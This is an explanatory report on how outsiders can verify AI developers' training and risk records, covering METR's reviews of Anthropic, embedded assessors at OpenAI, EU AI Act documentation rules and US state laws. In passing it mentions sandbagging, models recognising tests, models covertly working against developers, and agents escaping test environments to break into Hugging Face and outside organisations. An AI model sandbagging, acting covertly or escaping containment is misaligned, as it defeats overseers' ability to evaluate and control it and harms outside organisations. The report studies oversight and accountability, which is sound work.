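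METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons from outside the report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and there were no public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A Verifier who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved a document with an inadequate argument, and the same argument might fail for a stronger model. Access to the underlying records also matters, because a reader with only the published summary could not have found the miscounted answer.

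### What a risk report can and cannot establish

A dated risk report puts the developer on record about which models it tested, which thresholds it thought they might reach, and which safeguards it chose. Anthropic's August report, for instance, describes monitoring models during training and evaluation, running them in isolated environments, and reviewing code changes. An inspector could check each of these against the company's systems.

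An evaluation report can name a model without identifying the exact weights that were tested. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a small number of tests itself over ten business days. From this, a reader can learn roughly when the model was tested and what it was called, but a developer can keep training a model after the tests without changing its name. A fingerprint of the tested checkpoint, recorded with the results, would show whether the released weights were the same.

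A developer may have a model that its risk reports and training logs don't mention. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the August document revealed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Readers learned of Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

A test score is a lower limit on what a model can do with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. Better instructions might have produced a higher score, or the model might have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges both kinds of doubt in the August report, which lists as limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes and may recognise tests more often than it believes. Saved checkpoints help because a Verifier can retest them once better methods exist.

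### METR's assessment with internal data

METR released a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review of the August report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. A passage from the study quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) also mentions measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

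METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. The study is therefore a good test of what a capable outsider can conclude from a developer's records and staff, but it did not test what happens when the developer is dishonest. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR wrote that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

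Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

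That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

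Internal records improved the estimate by adding models that public data leaves out. METR knew the day each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with no lasting change in pace. Including the newer internal models made that argument harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

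METR also had to judge what caused the acceleration, because the threshold applies only if AI is plausibly responsible. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

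In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It may still be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the gains from better algorithms. The growth rates of the two then add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles,

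required speed-up of algorithmic progress = 2 + (growth rate of compute ÷ old growth rate of algorithms)

This comes to 3 if the two used to grow equally fast and 2.5 if compute grew half as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, so labour must speed up by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because new ideas become harder to find. Small changes in these assumptions change the result a great deal, so a Verifier could not confidently infer the pace of a company's progress from a staff survey.

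Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the study, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Cotra, these include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. METR explained how it reached the 1.9, so outsiders can dispute that figure, but they have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust.

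### What the developer knew, and when

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Its policy allows it to make this judgment from expectation alone. The company based the judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models.

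Cotra had read METR's study and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's wording let it accept the consequences of the threshold without conceding that point. The difference matters to a Verifier, who can use benchmark scores and dates to confirm or refute a claim about past progress, but can check an expectation now only against the internal forecasts that led to it. A threshold based on expectation has the advantage of taking effect before the danger arrives, but the developer then decides when it has been met.

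Suppose a model Anthropic trained in late 2026 later caused serious harm, and an investigator wanted to know whether the company had seen the pace of its research as a risk. Poor memory and self-interest would make later interviews less reliable. The August report predates the harm, so knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced it. Its private version would show that the company already considered a factor above two plausible, and its list of limitations would show which testing failures the company had thought of. The same documents could also help the company by showing that it made a reasonable estimate and acted on it.

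Comparing the private and public versions would also show what the company knew but did not publish. METR has read the private version, so people outside the company know what it contained. METR had similar access for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which notes that the reviewers received drafts both with and without redactions. An investigator with legal powers could ask for the originals. Mowshowitz has urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR study and whatever else the company knows.

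Admissions usually deserve more weight than reassurances, because a developer that wants to look safe has little reason to make false admissions. This is less clear for the statements in the S-1, because investors may read rapid progress as good news even where the company presents it as a risk.

### Embedded assessors and redaction rights

How much an outside reviewer can see and publish depends on its agreement with the developer, and the terms vary even for the same document. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the evaluation of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed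 off on it.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced broader terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had given six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four assessor organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors have published their own terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

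| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Access | Particular terms on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, outputs from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | None beyond OpenAI's general terms |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and records of interventions | No redaction just because a finding is unfavourable; limits on using conversations with staff |
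| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, transcripts, safety case documents | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Researchers embedded at the company | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication as the work progresses |

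METR's assignment comes closest to the work of a Verifier, because it concerns the records of one identified training run. Apollo's terms address how to report what employees say, a problem any inspector who interviews engineers will have. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

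Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. But it cannot publish results on internal-only models, which outsiders otherwise know the least about.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing its scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits could prevent Apollo from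 reaching a definite finding.

The companies have real reasons for confidentiality. Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's study harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If the pace of AI research is itself a danger, publishing those details would add to it. Outside reviewers can also be hacked. In August, METR disclosed on its *Updates* page that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

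Still, what a Verifier needs could fairly be called "compute and training information", so the argument for secrecy is strongest for the most useful evidence. Some redactions remove less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. When redactions do remove the main evidence, other researchers cannot check the reasoning for mistakes, and readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR wrote of the November study.

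Transluce's agreement is a partial remedy. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so at least one body other than the company's management can compare the published conclusions with the evidence.

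## Which records the law requires and regulators can obtain

METR and the other outside assessors see only what a developer agrees to show them. A regulator can demand records, but only about the models its law covers and only if the developer has kept them. The European Union has the most detailed rules. American states ask mostly for public statements, and a federal duty to report large training runs lasted less than fifteen months.

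### Which models the EU rules cover

EU duties fall on "providers", meaning companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. BLOOM's training took about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the lower threshold but far below the upper one. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took fifty times the upper threshold.

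A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Unlike most of these rules, this one can apply during training. But the provider counts the FLOP itself, so if it undercounts or says nothing, the Commission has no filing to examine. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

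Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains somebody else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only its own changes. If a model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could put almost 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning into it, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold, and generally not have to give the AI Office any documents. This gap could become important as post-training grows. The guidelines are not binding, though, and the Commission says it will look at each case.

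### What is public and what the AI Office must ask for

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, sets out the duties that apply to every provider. Providers must write technical documentation for the authorities and a separate set for companies that build products on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The summary is the only one of these training records that the public sees.

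The summary follows a template from the AI Office. The provider names the large public datasets it used and lists the internet domains from which it scraped the most data, normally the top 10 per cent by volume. It describes licensed, user and synthetic data in more general terms. A newspaper can learn from the summary that its site was in the crawl, but not how many of its articles remained after filtering.

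The technical documentation goes much further. *Annex XI*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets the minimum contents:

- the architecture and the number of parameters (weights);
- the training methods and main design choices, with the reasons for them;
- the type and provenance of the data, how the provider obtained and filtered it, and how much there was;
- the compute, the training time and the energy used;
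- for systemic-risk models, the evaluation results and any adversarial testing or fine-tuning.

A provider has to hand over this documentation only when the AI Office asks for it. National authorities can request it through the Office. Open-source developers do not have to prepare it unless their model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

A provider can satisfy the annex with written descriptions and a few totals. The annex does not mention checkpoints, loss curves, data order or lab notebooks. Article 53 does allow the Commission to set how providers must measure compute and energy, so that the documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable".

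### The documentation form

Most of the large providers rely on the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission endorsed as a way to show compliance. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. Companies outside the Code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

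The Code turns Annex XI into a *Model Documentation Form*, with columns that show who may see each answer. The provider ticks boxes for where the data came from, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data. It then explains in a recommended 300 words how it obtained and selected the data, including which models and methods produced any synthetic data, information that many data logs lack. The recommended lengths for the other descriptions are 400 words for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main design choices.

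On the form, developers must give the AI Office total compute to at least two significant figures, but national authorities get only the order of magnitude. For chip time, one significant figure is enough even for the AI Office. The declared training of the 70-billion-weight model described earlier needed 4.4 million chip-hours, or about 183,000 chip-days, which the developer could enter as 2 × 10^5. If the real total had been 5.9 million chip-hours, or about 246,000 chip-days, the developer could enter the same figure, and the rounding would hide 1.5 million unexplained chip-hours. The Office would have to notice that it needed a more precise figure and ask for one.

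The form also has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash (a fingerprint of the file), "where available".

The *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to update the form, keep each earlier version until ten years after the model went on the market, and protect the information from "unintended alterations". This wording covers accidental changes but does little to stop a company from rewriting its own file, because nobody outside the company holds a copy or a cryptographic fingerprint of the file until the Office makes a request.

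### The Model Report

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to give the AI Office one document without being asked, a Model Report, by the time they put a systemic-risk model on the market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the Office believes a provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The public gets only a summary, and only as far as one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Office should therefore receive the kind of passage that Anthropic blacked out of METR's published study, provided the Model Report includes it.

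The report needs only a high-level description of the training method and data, but the provider must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a model misbehaved in one transcript out of ten, the chance that five random samples would show no misbehaviour is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. With fifty samples, it would be about half a per cent. The Office may ask for more samples, but the provider draws them.

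A provider must also involve independent outside evaluators, unless it can justify doing without them, and must attach their available reports. It normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months and includes a changelog.

Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, the evaluations and the safety measures for at least ten years after release, and documents about serious incidents for at least five. They must also keep track of key decisions about risk, but they can leave these records in separate company files until the Office asks for them. A provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

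### Demanding documents and examining models

The Commission can request any of this documentation under *Article 91*, along with "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That phrase allows it to request training logs, checkpoints and notebooks. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

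However, a provider can hand over only what still exists. The Code's retention periods apply to descriptions of training and evaluation, and neither the Code nor Annex XI sets one for raw logs. A company that deletes its intermediate checkpoints to save space may not break any documentation rule, and the Commission would have only the company's summary of them.

Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API (a connection that lets outside software query the model) or other technical means, including source code. Such an evaluation could expose an understated capability, but the AI Office would learn much less about how many failed runs came before the model or whether the company has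 another model.

*Article 101* caps fines at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", whether intentionally or through negligence. How well this deters false records depends on the chance of detection. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a fine of up to €600 million, but if it puts its chance of being found out at one in ten, the expected fine is at most €60 million. Whether an answer is "incomplete" also depends on the question, so a company can lawfully omit a great deal while fully answering a narrow request.

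The European Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a hearing before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. The Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and says it may use its formal powers where talks fall short. Staffing also limits enforcement, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

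### The first requests, August to December 2026

The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their further duties. Euractiv reports that, besides answering the copyright questions, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the security questions did not go to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them.

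The security questions concern policies and practices, so a company could answer them fully without consulting its training logs. The AI Office also launched a whistleblower tool, which may reveal more undeclared work because an employee can report a training run that the company's files leave out.

The next requests followed two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

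Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

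### The dispute over internal testing

The companies may have a defence that would keep many training records from the Commission. Article 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers have argued that the exemption covers them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google has since disclosed that a Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a test, so whether the exemption applies will affect more than two developers.

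There are decent arguments on the other side. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and the duty to notify can begin before training ends. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption in Article 2 also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It is hard to say whether a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment, but didn't, counts as real-world testing.

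Whether the exemption applies may depend on which model the company was testing, since it ends when a model goes on the market and a developer can test a released model and its unreleased successor in the same week. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use can also count as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that runs an unreleased model only in its own research would have the best claim to the exemption. If the Court of Justice accepts that claim, the Commission could demand a full account of the runs behind released models and still have no right to ask about the experiments that take up most of a developer's computing budget.

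### California's training-data law

California's disclosure rule for training data is in a separate statute, Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians. It has no compute threshold and only a few exceptions, such as systems for national security. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The statute lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points in general ranges, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

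The developer must also give the dates when it first used the datasets. An investigator who later obtained the training logs could check those dates against the logs, but the statute creates no right to request the logs or any other documents. It also names no agency to receive or review the summaries and sets no penalty of its own, which leaves enforcement to California's general law on unfair business practices.

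xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to stop the law. It argued that the disclosures would take its trade secrets without compensation, compel it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and rest on terms too vague to follow. In March 2026 Jesus Bernal, a federal district judge, refused a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because it had not identified a dataset or method different enough from its competitors' to qualify as a trade secret. The refusal left the law in force without deciding the case.

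A trade secret loses its value once competitors can read it, so xAI's first argument is strongest against publication. It would be weaker against a rule like Article 53, under which the detailed documentation goes to a regulator that must keep it confidential.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's Senate Bill 53, also in force since January 2026, deals with catastrophic risk. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators in them.

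Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing what the redactions protect, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could therefore look for the originals after an accident, but the statute has no equivalent of Article 91, so the state's Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers or go to court. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

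California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. This requirement applies to work that the EU exemption may cover. The public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The summaries need not list training runs, but they could alert the state to a powerful model that a developer has never released.

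New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state has already opened registration for these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires an audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much the audits add will depend on which records the auditors examine. Comparing a company's published framework with its own account of following it will reveal little beyond contradictions, but auditors could test whether that account is true if they can sample job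 logs and evaluation records.

### The federal order that lapsed

For a time the federal government had a rule closer to what a Verifier needs. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce about their current and planned training, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests.

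The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and capacity. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H800 chips. A cluster that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days at 35 per cent utilisation. With both reports, the government could have compared the training that companies declared with the computing capacity available for it, and asked what the rest of the capacity was used for. If one company owned the cluster and another rented it, the two reports would have come from different companies.

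In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The state laws that followed brought back the 10^26 threshold but did not require reports on clusters.

### Who sees each record, and who must check it

In the table, "no" means that the law obliges nobody to verify the record, even where an authority may choose to.

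| Record | Law or code | Who sees it | Must anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | EU AI Act, Article 53 | Public | No |
| Technical documentation | EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | AI Office, on request | No |
| Notice that a model has reached 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Commission, within two weeks | No, though the Commission must assess any claim that the model poses no systemic risk |
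| Model Report | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | AI Office, normally at release; public summary where necessary | Outside evaluators normally test the model; nobody must audit the report |
| Old versions of the form, key risk decisions | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer keeps them; AI Office on request | No |
| Training-data documentation | California AB 2013 | Public | No |
| Safety framework and model summaries | California SB 53 | Public, with redactions; developer keeps the full information for five years | No |
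| Summaries of risk from internal use | California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Safety framework and incident reports | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public for frameworks; the state for incidents | No |
| Audit of a large frontier developer | Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Raw logs, checkpoints, lab notebooks | None by name | Developer; the Commission if it needs them to assess compliance and they still exist | No |

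## How reliable self-reported records have been

The laws on AI training records require almost nobody to check that the records are true. A regulator can therefore rely on them only as far as organisations describe themselves honestly and carefully when they don't expect a check. Researchers have begun to study this for AI, though mostly from public documents. Food, pollution and nuclear inspectors have compared self-reports with measurements for decades and have often found large errors.

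A record can mislead its reader in at least six ways:

| What went wrong | Example | Could a reader notice from the document alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Not published | A developer releases a model without the summary of training data that EU law requires | Yes, if the reader knows the model exists |
| Too vague | "Publicly available data" as the only description of a source | Yes |
| Honestly mistaken | BLOOM's final perplexity, which did not match its loss | Sometimes, if two figures conflict |
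| Incomplete | The log of a released model's run, without the experiments before it | Rarely |
| Destroyed | Two book datasets that OpenAI deleted in 2022 | Only if something else mentions them |
| False | Pollution readings that auditors in India put just under the legal limit | Seldom from one report, sometimes from hundreds |

Researchers who work from published documents can count the missing and vague ones, but they will overlook most omissions and falsehoods. They also cannot tell from a wrong figure alone whether it was an honest mistake or a lie. Evidence of intent usually comes from messages, drafts, or a run of errors that all favour the author.

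### EU training-data summaries

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched model repositories, company legal pages and technical reports for the public summaries of training content that the AI Act requires (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They began with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found no summaries from any of them, although the duty had applied to new models since August 2025. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. Elsewhere the researchers found four summaries, along with a Microsoft document that had a similar layout but a different title.

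The researchers turned the AI Office's template into 242 questions and scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to the important questions. They combined the scores into two percentages, one for transparency (whether the answers are clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand them). One researcher scored the answers and another reviewed the scores, which is a weaker test than two people scoring independently.

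The best summary, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, scored 93 per cent for transparency and 97 for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33 and 25, and the other three summaries scored between 71 and 95. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Hugging Face had entered some information about synthetic data in the wrong field, a mistake that anyone with the template could spot. The same researchers argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that if small open-source teams could produce a decent summary, rich laboratories could too.

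The rich laboratories had published their summaries by early December. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the study, lists 80 summaries, 64 of them with grades from A+ to F.

| Developer | Graded summaries | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
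| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, with one C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |

Only 15 of the 64 summaries got a B or better for transparency, and most of those came from small firms, public bodies and open projects. Twenty-seven got a D+ or worse for usefulness. The Commission gained its power to fine in August, so the prospect of enforcement probably helped to get the summaries published, but it has not yet made them informative.

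The AI Office's template is one reason developers' records can reveal so little. Open Future, a European policy group, had proposed that developers give exact figures for the size and composition of their datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it criticizes the AI Office for settling for broad ranges. A developer can follow such a template faithfully and still tell a copyright holder very little. The group also said in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that major providers were not meeting even this lower standard.

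The lab calls its count of missing summaries preliminary. The law sets no single place to publish them, and a developer may think that one summary covers several models. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) that the disclosures apply to the model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If OpenAI trains a later release on different data without updating the summary, the summary will be inaccurate for that release.

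Files also change after people have graded them. The lab's page on *GPT-5.5* (2026) says the lab evaluated OpenAI's summary on 9 July, using a version last updated on 26 June. OpenAI's copy of the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July and labelled "v1". The lab saved an archived version, so readers can check for differences, but the "v1" label doesn't indicate that the file may have changed.

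None of the grades measures whether a summary is true. The lab gave the general section of the GPT-5.5 summary 94 out of 100 for correctness, but it had no training data to check the answers against. Bria AI declared that it trains only on licensed data, and it got high marks partly because the template requires little information about such data. It would have received the same marks if the declaration were false.

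### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers on what they disclose about data, compute and other matters. It is the third edition of the annual index. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

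The fall overstates how much individual companies changed, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some of the fall is real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google's report and model card for Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers asked about the delay.

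Developers seem to disclose more when their customers are businesses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the other nine on questions about what goes into a model, such as data and compute. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has its own legal risks to consider, and can switch suppliers if its current one won't answer questions.

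Despite IBM's near-perfect score, AI Accountability Lab could not find EU summaries for any of the four Granite models it lists as needing one. Either IBM has been open elsewhere but has not published the required summaries, or the summaries exist and the lab missed them, so their absence from one list is weak evidence of secrecy.

### Levels of disclosure

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the laws would miss most of their aims even if every developer filled in the template perfectly. They sort disclosures into five levels and ask which level each aim needs.

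| Level | What the developer provides | An aim it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Sizes, types of source, filtering, whether personal or copyrighted material is present | Learning that a model's training data includes personal data at all |
| 1b. Data supply chain | Who collected and labelled the data, licences, vendors, pay | Choosing a product whose maker pays data workers fairly |
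| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no to the question "is this document in the dataset?" | Letting an author find out whether the developer used her book |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples of the data, or the prompts that generated it | Judging whether the data represents a population |
| 2c. Full access | The whole dataset | Everything above |

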